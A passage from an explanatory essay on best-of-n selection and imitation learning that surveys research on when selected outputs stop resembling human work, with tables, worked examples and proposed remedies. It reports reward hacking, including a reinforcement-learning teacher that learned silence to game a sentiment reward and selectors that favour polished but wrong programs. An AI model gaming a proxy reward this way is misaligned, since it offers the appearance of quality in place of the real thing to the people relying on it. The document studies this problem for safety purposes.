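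An imitator's behavior in unfamiliar situations can be wrong because of too much confidence as well as too little. An overconfident imitator concentrates on one guess, which is often poor in situations unlike the demonstrations. A selector then has little variety to search through, but even a single draw may not resemble what the expert would do. Rudner and colleagues studied networks that predict continuous movements with a bell-shaped distribution, so their finding may not apply to text.

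### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of their argument using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, as the imitator. The same base model played a student in a written conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. A separate program rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. A designer who expects good teachers to have happy students might think this reward reasonable. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

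The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes penalties on divergence from an earlier model as the most popular way, as of 2026, to keep a model from drifting too far during training on human feedback. Cohen and colleagues used a stricter version. They gave the teacher a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and designed its network so that the teacher could not exceed it.

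With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to give empty replies too. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and because empty turns are short, many of them fit into one conversation. The teacher also changed from double to single spacing, which made room for more. With only 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it still used nearly all its budget to make empty replies more likely.

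The first few empty turns used up most of the divergence budget. After that, the base model gave a high probability to further silence, because it continues whatever pattern the text has established, so the teacher could stay silent while adding almost no divergence. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, empty responses were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They recommend that developers monitor total divergence instead of divergence per token.

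OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the teacher named first, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

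Cohen and colleagues argue that the silence was not human-like by converting the smaller budget, 10 nats, into a frequency of one in e<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data shows a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was more than 10 nats from the people it imitated, much as in the coin example.

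This is a judgment about plausibility, since nobody counted the conversations. Web text may well include damaged transcripts with blank turns. The conversion is also exact only for a teacher that shows the pattern in every conversation, and the 10-nat teacher did not always show it. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. They also say it did not test the whole theory. The theory predicts simple behavior because maximizing reward is simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for other reasons.

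A LessWrong commenter compared Cohen and colleagues' result to adversarial images, in which a slight change to the pixels makes a classifier fail. In both cases, an optimizer finds a large effect within a small permitted distance. The commenter suggested checking whether the output looks normal at several scales, since a conversation made of individually likely tokens can still look very odd when summarized.

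### How much of this applies to best-of-n

The Mixtral experiment used reinforcement learning, which can steer a conversation one token at a time, whereas best-of-n can select a silent conversation only if the imitator happens to produce a whole one. If a policy shows some pattern in every conversation and stays within 10 nats of the imitator, the imitator must show that pattern in at least one conversation in 22,000. Drawing that many conversations is practical. At 20 nats, the minimum falls to one in 485 million, and finding the pattern could take far more samples.

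Even if the batch contains a silent conversation, best-of-n returns it only if it scores higher than everything else there. A conversation with a cheerful student who gives many short, happy replies would score higher. So best-of-n with the same reward might return something much better than silence, and the experiment does not settle the question.

Theorem 1 is even less of a concern for best-of-n, because elaborate schemes are much harder to reach by selection than by training. If a harmful policy takes 100 extra bits to describe, the theorem may guarantee it a probability of only one in 2<sup>100</sup>, and finding it by sampling could take around 10<sup>30</sup> draws. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could switch to the same policy with a budget of about 70 nats.

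The finding about the imitator itself does carry over. An imitator can give small probabilities to behavior that people show far more rarely, or never, and simple patterns such as repetition and silence are much more likely to appear than complicated ones. A shop that selects among 20,000 replies to an unfamiliar kind of complaint should expect some of them to show these patterns.

### When the imitator cannot do what people do

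An imitator can also act unlike a person because it lacks the person's abilities, rather than because it is hedging. The block-stacking robot in *Against mimicry* cannot stack blocks as fast as the person does, so it imitates the person best by toppling the pile every time. The usual training loss leads to the same result, because it gives credit for toppling the pile, which the person does 5% of the time, but none for stacking the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

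The trainer wants the system to succeed slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that the outcome depends on how a system approximates an objective it cannot meet. The objective, "do what the person does", does not specify which substitute would be acceptable.

Language models have similar limits. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so it cannot use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Across this sentence and the matching one that starts with "He", any trigram model must be wrong at least half the time. No fluent speaker would make that mistake so often, and more training text would not fix it.

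In another example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten trials to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time, though the word has only one. This is probably because language models receive text as tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Greater ability can therefore remove a particular failure of this kind, but an imitator will still need substitutes for any human skills it lacks.

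Christiano proposed a partial fix in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The person performs the task in a way the machine can copy, for example by stacking the blocks slowly. An evaluator tries to tell the two apart. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to pass for the machine while still completing the task. Only the person optimizes for results in the world, so Christiano considers a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

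The procedure makes the machine less capable, because it can learn only tasks that it and the person can both do in ways the evaluator cannot tell apart. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine cannot learn to move at all. The procedure also takes a lot of human labor, and the person needs to understand the evaluator well enough to know what would fool it.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

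Truncation is a remedy that takes much less computation. It sets the probability of some tokens to zero before each random pick. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, often 90% or 95%.

To explain why truncation improves text, Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of the true human distribution and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution. The smoothing distribution gives every word a little probability, which protects the model from infinite loss. Truncation is meant to remove the smoothing and recover the set of words that people might use.

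Even a small amount of smoothing matters in long texts. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being one that no person would write there, 26% of 300-token letters will contain at least one. A single bad token can also spoil the text that follows. The researchers showed this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. When smoothing inserted a word that did not belong, the resulting sequence was not in the model's training data. The model's next predictions then came only from smoothing, and it produced gibberish.

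If the amount of smoothing were known, a cutoff could remove every non-human token while losing as few human ones as possible. In practice developers have to guess, and a wrong guess removes things people do say. With top-p set to 95%, for example, GPT-2 large can follow "Donald" only with "Trump", because "Trump" has a probability of 96%. Hewitt and colleagues designed an alternative, called η-sampling, which removes a word only if it is unlikely both in absolute terms and relative to how uncertain the model is about the next word. Human judges found its long documents more plausible than top-p's in 53% of comparisons, and top-p's more plausible in 40%.

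Truncation sets e to exactly zero for the letters it excludes, so no number of draws will produce them. But it applies to one token at a time, and a very unlikely letter may contain no unlikely tokens. A letter that results from 20 successive choices, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million. No sensible cutoff would remove any of those choices, even if nobody would write the resulting letter.

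Truncation can also strengthen simple patterns. When GPT-2 large received prompts in which a phrase already repeated several times, it continued the repetition in 47% of cases with top-p and 26% with η-sampling. Once repetition is the most likely continuation, a strict cutoff removes the words that would have ended it. Similarly, it could keep a conversation silent once it has fallen silent.

Hewitt and colleagues warn that nobody knows which kinds of longer text truncation rules out, and that it could prevent models from discussing names and topics that are already rare. Truncation can therefore make text less human-like as well as more, because the tail it removes contains unusual human writing as well as errors.

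### Asking for help when models disagree

A more principled remedy is to build an imitator that deliberately underestimates probabilities. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues proved the bound on dangerous events for this design. The imitator keeps many models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's choices. At each step it takes the best-supported models and gives every action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

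Suppose the leading models' probabilities for an action range from 11% to 44%. The imitator then takes that action without asking 11% of the time. If even one leading model gives an action a probability of zero, the imitator never takes it without asking.

As long as the true description of the demonstrator remains among the leading models, the imitator is guaranteed to be no more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action unassisted. This fixes the weak point in the amplification bound, which can now start from the human probability. If a clerk would write some harmful letter once in a billion cases, best-of-1,000 could return an unassisted copy of it at most once in a million. A letter no clerk would ever write has zero probability of being returned unassisted.

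Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the design in a small simulation of a travel agent who chooses types of restaurant for three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. Clients made requests in only about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

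The formal bounds are far weaker than this performance. One theorem limits the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking for help. If all the models in the simulation start with equal weight, that limit is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>. The finite sum proves that requests for help eventually become rare, but it is of no practical use for predicting how many there will be.

The design also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. And there is no general method for deciding how much support a model needs to count as a leading one. In their later paper, Cohen and colleagues recommend the pessimistic imitator as the reference point for a KL penalty, because a policy's divergence from the imitator is always at least as large as its divergence from the trusted person. They summarize the change as replacing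 "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". But they had no practical way to build such an imitator for language models, and they were reluctant to endorse a simple ensemble of models where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with existing models. A program picks one of several models at random, draws an output from it and calculates that output's probability under each model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the lowest few of these values divided by the average of all of them. Otherwise it tries again, and if it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer.

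Suppose the program compares the average of the lowest two probabilities with the average of all three models' probabilities. If every model gives a draft a probability of one in 1,000, the program always accepts it. If one model gives it one in 1,000 and the others give it one in a billion, the program accepts it only about three times in a million. The program therefore rejects almost every error that is peculiar to one model, but accepts errors that all the models share.

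The method's risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. With R = 10 and safe models that go wrong once in a million outputs, the risk is at most one in 100,000. If the shop then chose the best of 20 such outputs, the bound would rise to one in 5,000. The main drawback is that the program can refuse to answer. Kalai and colleagues caution that even harmless language models may overlap very little in the long texts they produce, in which case the program will seldom answer.

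One reader in the LessWrong discussion also objected that keeping an AI close to human behavior works only until somebody wants it to do something they could not do themselves. The reader would happily reward a program for winning at chess or curing malaria, even if no person would have thought of some of the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance, and aim for results that are "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

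Pessimism can also be applied in the selector, so the imitator can still produce unusual candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n, using a method inspired by a technique for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The paper proves that cautious selection improves on ordinary best-of-n in a deliberately simplified setting, which it does not present as a realistic model of language. The candidates still include the imitator's tail errors, so protection depends on the selector scoring them below good human work.

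## When the selector prefers mistakes to good human work

Best-of-n returns one of the imitator's rare errors only if that error outscores every ordinary sample in the batch. Drawing more samples raises the top score among the errors and the top score among the ordinary samples, and which is higher can change as n grows.

Suppose 99.9% of the shop's drafts are ordinary letters whose proxy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 0.1% are glitches that no clerk would write, and the selector gives each of them a score of exactly 4. Only about one ordinary letter in 31,600 scores higher. The shop sends a glitch when the batch contains at least one and no ordinary letter in it scores above 4. For a batch of n drafts, the probability of this is (1 − a)<sup>n</sup> − (1 − a − g)<sup>n</sup>, where a is the chance that a draft is an ordinary letter scoring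 above 4 and g is the chance that it is a glitch.

The last column of the table assumes that glitches are worthless and that an ordinary letter's quality is the share of ordinary letters it outscores.

| Drafts (n) | Average score of the best ordinary letter | Chance of sending a glitch | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 61% | 0.39 |
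| 10,000 | 3.9 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 4% | 0.96 |

The risk of selecting a glitch rises at first because larger batches are more likely to contain one. A batch of ten drafts seldom does, although the selector nearly always picks a glitch when there is one. With a thousand drafts, 63% of batches contain a glitch, and the selector picks it in almost all of those. The risk peaks at about 87%, with roughly 3,500 drafts.

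The chance of selecting a glitch then falls. Every glitch scores 4, so once nearly every batch contains one, more of them make no difference, while the best ordinary letter keeps improving as batches grow. A batch of 10,000 contains a letter that beats the glitches 27% of the time, and a batch of 100,000 contains one 96% of the time. Selection makes a glitch about 610 times as likely with a batch of 1,000, but only about 42 times as likely with a batch of 100,000.

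If glitch scores have no ceiling, the risk may never fall. Suppose each glitch scores 4 plus a random, exponentially distributed bonus that averages 1 point. Large bonuses are rare but always possible. A batch of 100,000 drafts contains about a hundred glitches, and the best of them typically scores about 9. The best ordinary letter scores about 4.4, and an ordinary letter reaches 9 about once in 10<sup>19</sup> draws. The shop would send a glitch practically every time, and drawing more drafts would widen the gap between the best glitch and the best ordinary letter.

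The result depends on which kind of output is most common among the roughly one in n draws that score highest. In the original example, glitches make up 43% of the letters that score at least 3, 95% of those that score at least 3.9, and none of those above 4.

Some selectors can give good and bad outputs the same top score. A test suite, for example, cannot rank one passing program above another. If 5% of an imitator's programs are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass every test, best-of-n with random tie-breaking returns a wrong program about one time in six once n is large, and drawing more samples doesn't lower that rate.

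### How often quality can change direction

Research on this problem starts from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton released in 2022. According to Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, it showed that if the reward model is imperfect, raising n at first improves the outputs of best-of-n but eventually makes them worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

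Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the top-scoring draft of many is probably one that the selector overrated. Under the conditions of their main theorem, average quality changes direction at most once as the number of drafts grows, so it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

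The glitch example fits none of these, because average quality rises with score through the ordinary letters, falls at the glitches and rises again for the few letters above them. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more flexible rule in *Whether or Where?*. They rank outputs by score and plot the average true quality at each rank. As n grows, the quality of best-of-n cannot change direction more often than this curve does, so for the shop's drafts it can change direction at most twice.

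Standard tests of a selector can easily miss such a sharp drop. When best-of-n picks from 64 draws, 47% of the outputs it returns come from the top 1% of the ranking. A defect confined to that 1% can therefore determine nearly half of what users receive while barely affecting the selector's average accuracy.

A trial with small batches cannot rule out a later decline either. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that, for any batch sizes a developer has tested, another pattern of quality could give almost the same results at those sizes but lose the whole benefit of selection in larger batches. The shop could see steady improvement up to 256 drafts and still not know whether it would last at 10,000.

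### Why a small average error is not enough

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much damage an imperfect selector can do given its mean squared error on the original model's outputs, written ε². They also measure the original model's coverage of good outputs by how much a better policy would have to raise the probability of the outputs it prefers. If 5% of the shop's drafts are excellent, a policy that always sent an excellent one would make each of those drafts 20 times as likely, so the coverage coefficient is 20. A lower coefficient means good outputs are easier to find.

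Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most C/n + √(nε²), where C is the coverage coefficient and scores run from 0 to 1. As n grows, the coverage term, C/n, shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain something good, but the error term, √(nε²), grows.

The error part comes from rare drafts that the selector overrates. Suppose its average squared error, ε², is 0.0001, which makes its typical error 0.01. With that average, it could overrate 1% of drafts by 0.1 and judge the rest perfectly, and a batch of 100 would typically contain one overrated draft. It could also overrate one draft in 10,000 by a full point, the entire scale, and a batch of 10,000 would typically contain one such draft. Larger batches are therefore more likely to include rare, severe errors that barely affect the average. With a coverage coefficient of 20, the sum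 of the two parts is smallest at about 250 draws, but this is only a rough guide because it omits constants.

Huang and colleagues also prove that this growth occurs in the worst case. For any sufficiently large n, they construct a problem in which best-of-n falls short by about √(nε²), even though good outputs are easy to find. It fails because the selector overrates some responses that are improbable under the original model.

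In theory, the mistakes the selector prefers need not be non-human. A clerk's unusually persuasive but false letter would fit the construction as well as a glitch would. But a reward model learns from examples, and its training data will include few of the imitator's rarest outputs. The outputs least like a person's are therefore also a likely place for the selector's largest errors.

### What an extreme score reveals

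When n is large, the shape of the selector's error distribution matters more than the size of its average error. Gui, Shao and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the proxy score is true quality plus a random error independent of quality. True quality has an upper limit, so an extreme score can come from either a good output or a large error.

Suppose two equally common kinds of draft have true qualities of 0 and 1, and the selector gives a draft a score of 6, so its error is 5 if it is the better kind and 6 if it is the worse. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 5 is about 245 times as likely as an error of 6, so the draft is almost certainly the better kind. If errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are much more common, the score is weaker evidence. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, the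 draft is only about twice as likely to be the better kind as the worse. At a score of 100, it is only about 4% more likely, so the score is almost uninformative.

Best-of-n has three possible outcomes in this model as n grows. With normal errors, quality keeps improving towards the best available. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually returns to that of a single random draw. This last outcome occurs even if only a tiny share of the errors come from a heavy-tailed source, though a smaller share delays it.

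A return to random quality does little harm to human-likeness. The selected output won because of a huge error in the selector's score that was unrelated to the output's content, so it resembles an ordinary sample from the imitator. Selection becomes dangerous when the size of the error depends on the output.

Gui, Shao and colleagues show that this dependence can make selection worse than a random draw even when all errors are normally distributed. If the selector's errors vary most for the worst outputs, those outputs eventually get the highest scores as n grows, because a wide spread matters more in the far tail than a low average. In one of their simulations, quality declined as n grew even though the selector's rank accuracy was 83%. Glitches could plausibly have the same effect, since a reward model trained on ordinary letters may give very low or very high scores to letters that repeat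 "sorry" nine hundred times.

### When wrong answers have the wider spread

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe how correct and wrong answers compete on questions with checkable answers. If a share p of the original model's answers is correct, a batch of n contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every wrong one.

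Two comparisons then determine how accuracy changes with n. At small n, it matters whether a typical correct answer outscores a typical wrong one. At large n, only the upper tails matter. The combinations give four phases:

| Typical answers | Extreme scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher | Correct answers win | Improves |
| Wrong answers score higher | Correct answers win | Declines, then improves |
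| Correct answers score higher | Wrong answers win | Improves, then declines |
| Wrong answers score higher | Wrong answers win | Declines |

If the selector's scores for correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, the selected answer depends mostly on the average scores when the number of samples, n, is small, and on the spreads when n is large. If correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy improves and then declines as n grows. The top wrong answer's score catches up with the top correct answer's at roughly n = exp(d²/(2s²)), where d is the difference between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations.

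This number is extremely sensitive to the spreads. If the averages differ by 2 points, the wrong answers catch up after about 3,000 draws when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, but only after about 80 trillion when they are 1 and 1.25. The same selector could therefore be safe at any practical n for one type of request and fail after a few thousand draws for another.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on stored answers to math and programming problems. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, wrong answers also had the wider spread of scores, which is the condition for an eventual decline.

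Despite this, selection kept helping on average. With one 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% with 32 draws to 39.5% with 8,192, but accuracy on problems where reward hacking occurred fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Average accuracy can therefore improve while some tasks get much worse. Many of the predicted declines seem to lie beyond 8,192 draws.

One of the language models, Pythia-12B, is a base model, so its results bear most directly on imitators. On competition math, the same Skywork reward model's scores had a variance of 20 for Pythia's wrong answers and 19 for its correct ones. For an instruction-tuned Llama model, the variances were 12 and 7.1. With these figures, the formula gives a crossover of roughly 25,000 draws for Llama and an unreachable number for Pythia. The variances pool many problems, so they don't predict when selection will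 fail on any particular one, but they provide no evidence that a base model's mistakes are especially likely to be selected.

The study also counts all wrong answers the same, whether they are arithmetic slips that a student might make or pages of nonsense that happen to score well. The decline in accuracy shows that the selector came to prefer mistakes, but it doesn't show whether people make mistakes of that kind.

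### What the winning mistakes look like

Gui, Shao and colleagues come closer to an answer because they examined the wrong outputs that selectors ranked highest. They used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four chat models, and thirteen reward models scored the responses on five benchmarks. In six of the 65 combinations of benchmark and reward model, the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programs.

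Some of these failures began after very few draws. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three other reward models, a single random draw was more accurate than any selection, and best-of-32 lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

The winning wrong programs looked "polished rather than malformed". They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function, and document it, but less likely to include examples or checks. A hurried programmer who writes neat code without testing it makes mistakes like these, so the selectors seem to have chosen poor work that was still recognizably human. The comparison is descriptive, and the researchers do not claim that neatness caused the high scores.

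In a separate test, the researchers drew 256 answers to each of 500 math problems from a Qwen chat model and scored them with the reward model Tulu-3 8B. When Tulu scored each answer together with its question, the accuracy of the top-scoring answer did not clearly decline as the number of draws grew. When Tulu received only the answer, presented as though the user had written it, accuracy peaked at 4 draws and fell by 6 percentage points by 256. In this answer-only condition, the top-scoring 1% of answers were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to include a final answer that a program could extract.

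The change of format seems to have mattered, since hiding the question was not enough to cause the failure. When the researchers kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note that it was omitted, there was no longer a clear decline. Using a reward model for a purpose it was not trained for may therefore change which of the imitator's outputs are chosen, even though the imitator stays the same.

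Neither test provides much evidence about very rare errors. A pool of 32 responses will usually contain no output that occurs once in a thousand draws, and a pool of 256 has less than a one-in-four chance of containing one. The collection also came from chat models, whose training removes some of a base model's odd behavior.

### A robot that chooses among 75 motions

In the most detailed recent experiment, Khattar and colleagues applied best-of-n to π<sub>0.5</sub>, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Such models learn largely from demonstrations, so π<sub>0.5</sub> is closer to an imitator than a chat assistant is.

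The researchers tested the robot arm in simulation on a benchmark called LIBERO-Safety. The arm had to complete tasks such as putting an apple on a plate, while grasping objects properly and avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. The 60 cases came from four groups, each with five instructions at three levels of difficulty. Each case was run ten times in each condition.

At each decision, the model proposed between 1 and 75 short motions. The selector simulated five control steps of each motion and scored it, weighting predicted safety and progress equally. The robot carried out the motion with the highest score, and the process repeated. The researchers added one of three faults to the selector's predictions but did not change the environment in which the robot acted. The faults were random errors of about 10 centimeters in the predicted positions of objects, a predicted arm that responded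 too weakly to commands, and one that responded too strongly.

The table gives the results over all 60 cases. A safe completion is an episode in which the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint.

| Selection | Safe completions | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (one motion) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate predictions | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, position errors | 44.5% | 9.8% |
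| Best of 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Best of 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Faulty selection was still slightly better than none, but it lost most of the safety benefit. The proxy scores also became misleading. With position errors, the motions chosen from 75 candidates had an average predicted score of 0.190, while the same motions scored 0.020 in an accurate simulation.

Results on some tasks got much worse as the number of candidates grew. On the hardest human-safety tasks, when the predicted arm was too strong, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. A second comparison, with 18 runs per case, showed a similar decline. When the robot had to hand over a soda can with position errors, completions fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, though it broke no safety constraint. When it had to place a banana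 with an arm that was too weak, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50.

The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and the soda and banana figures come from ten episodes each. In the human-safety example, the average predicted score fell along with performance, so it is not a clear case of quality falling while the score rises.

A separate count gives better evidence of the mechanism. The researchers took saved decisions with position errors, discarded every motion that the selector predicted to be unsafe, and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. The number of choices that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The selector had predicted that all of these were safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have removed them. Still, 15 times as many candidates produced only 1.7 times as many of these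 errors, a much smaller increase than the amplification bound allows.

Khattar and colleagues measured task success and safety, but did not compare the chosen motions with a person's. People also knock into obstacles, and the robot broke a constraint in a tenth of episodes even without selection. The experiment is good evidence that a faulty selector favors bad motions it has misjudged, but weak evidence about motions no person would make, since 75 candidates would seldom include a very rare one.

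### Softer and more cautious selection

One remedy is soft selection, which picks a candidate at random instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Each candidate's chance of being picked is proportional to e^(strength × score), where strength is an adjustable setting. At zero strength every candidate has an equal chance, and as strength increases the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

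In the original glitch example, soft selection with a strength of 1 would send a glitch about 3% of the time in very large batches, compared with 73% for the best of 10,000. But the ordinary letters it sends would have an average score of only 1. A strength of 2 would raise that average to 2 and the share of glitches to 29%. If glitch scores had no ceiling and a heavy enough tail, the total weight of the glitches would far exceed that of the ordinary letters as the batch grew, at any strength above zero.

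Gui, Shao and colleagues use a version that avoids this problem by weighting candidates by rank instead of score, so a top-ranked output gets the same weight however high its score is. With a strength of 20, the top-ranked output becomes at most about 20 times as likely, however many candidates there are.

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing the selection strength, which in ordinary best-of-n is the number of draws. It finds the setting at which true quality peaks, so it requires a sample of outputs whose true quality is known. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. It has only one setting to tune and comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence.

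Pessimistic selection, from Huang and colleagues, limits how much the selector can favor any output. It draws a batch of candidates and computes a threshold from their scores. It never accepts a candidate below the threshold, and it accepts any other with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A caution setting determines the maximum factor by which selection can raise an output's probability, much as q does for a quantilizer. With a limit of 20, glitches that make up 0.1% of drafts could account for at most about 2% of the letters sent, even if their scores have no upper limit. Drawing more candidates brings the method closer to its intended probabilities without making it select more aggressively.

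Other remedies adjust the number of draws. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores as they arrive and treat the one with the higher average as the correct answers. They stop sampling if the other curve is wider and the estimated crossover has passed. They don't need to know which answers are correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues check the accuracy of top-ranked outputs on one set of prompts and cap n if that accuracy is below average. They then measure the effect on other prompts.

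The table shows how much each remedy gained over ordinary best-of-n, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Soft selection | Robot, arm too weak | 4.3 |
| Soft selection | Robot, arm too strong | 4.4 |
| Soft selection | Robot, position errors | 1.3 |
| Soft selection by rank | All 65 combinations | 0.7 |
| Soft selection by rank | Six failing combinations | 9.2 |
| Cap on n | All 65 combinations | 0.9 |
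| Cap on n | Six failing combinations | 9.2 |
| Pessimistic selection | School math, smallest reward model | 6.5 |
| Pessimistic selection | School math, largest reward model | −0.7 |
| Early stopping | All problems, Skywork 8B | −0.1 |
| Early stopping | Problems with reward hacking, Skywork 8B | 3.7 |

The remedies help most where best-of-n has already gone wrong and do little elsewhere, so they are useful as a safeguard. But several of the larger gains come from cases the researchers chose because ordinary selection failed there. Early stopping also reduced sampling by about 28% in the Skywork tests, which may be a better reason to use it than the change in accuracy.

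In the robot experiment, soft selection raised safe completions from the unsteered policy's 43.8% to 53.0% with the weak arm and 52.2% with the strong one. Ordinary best-of-75 achieved about half of that gain. The rest is only about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent, and the soft-selection figures are for the better settings among the four strengths tested.

Soft selection with these faulty predictions did slightly better than ordinary best-of-75 with accurate ones, which reached 49.8%. The difference could be chance. If it is real, even a perfect forecast of the next five control steps is an imperfect guide to finishing the task, and ordinary best-of-n relies on it too heavily.

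Khattar and colleagues also changed the weights the selector gave to safety and progress. The new weights helped on the hardest human-safety tasks, but with the weak arm they lowered overall safe completions from 54.2% to 48.8%. With position errors, the fitting procedure gave safety no weight, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

The results for pessimistic selection come from 12 pairings of a benchmark with a reward model, all using the small language model Phi-3-Mini. Pessimistic selection did better than best-of-8,192 in eight of them, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored pessimistic selection, because the researchers used its best caution setting and did not tune n for best-of-n. They suspect that the benchmarks left little room for improvement. Under their theory, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal when every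 answer is either right or wrong.

None of these rules tests whether a candidate resembles what a person would write. The cautious selection in *From Curiosity to Caution* comes closer, because it penalizes candidates that look unfamiliar. This guards against tail errors more directly than a general limit on selection does. It could also reject excellent but unusual human work, since a brilliant letter and a glitch may be equally unlike the letters the selector was trained on.

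Best-of-Tails, a tail-adaptive rule that Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed in 2026, estimates from the scores how heavy their upper tail is and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. But a heavy tail isn't always a reason for caution. Yano and colleagues point out that more draws can keep improving accuracy if the correct answers are the ones with extreme scores.

Gui, Shao and colleagues found evidence for this concern, although they could not test Best-of-Tails itself because their data lacked the normalized scores it requires. They compared ways of predicting where a cap on n would help. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than guessing. The actual accuracy of top-ranked outputs and the selector's ordinary rank accuracy both predicted it very well, but both require someone to check which outputs are correct. A developer worried about tail errors could use the same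 procedure but have people judge whether the top-scoring candidates are things a person might have written.

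## Whether selected outputs still look human when measured

Most experiments on best-of-n measure how often the selected outputs are correct or safe, which says little about whether they are human-like. Fewer studies compare the selected outputs directly with what people wrote or did in the same situation.

### Choosing among 20 social media replies

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to the shop's procedure, reported in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They asked nine open-weight language models, eight small and one with 70 billion parameters, to reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users.

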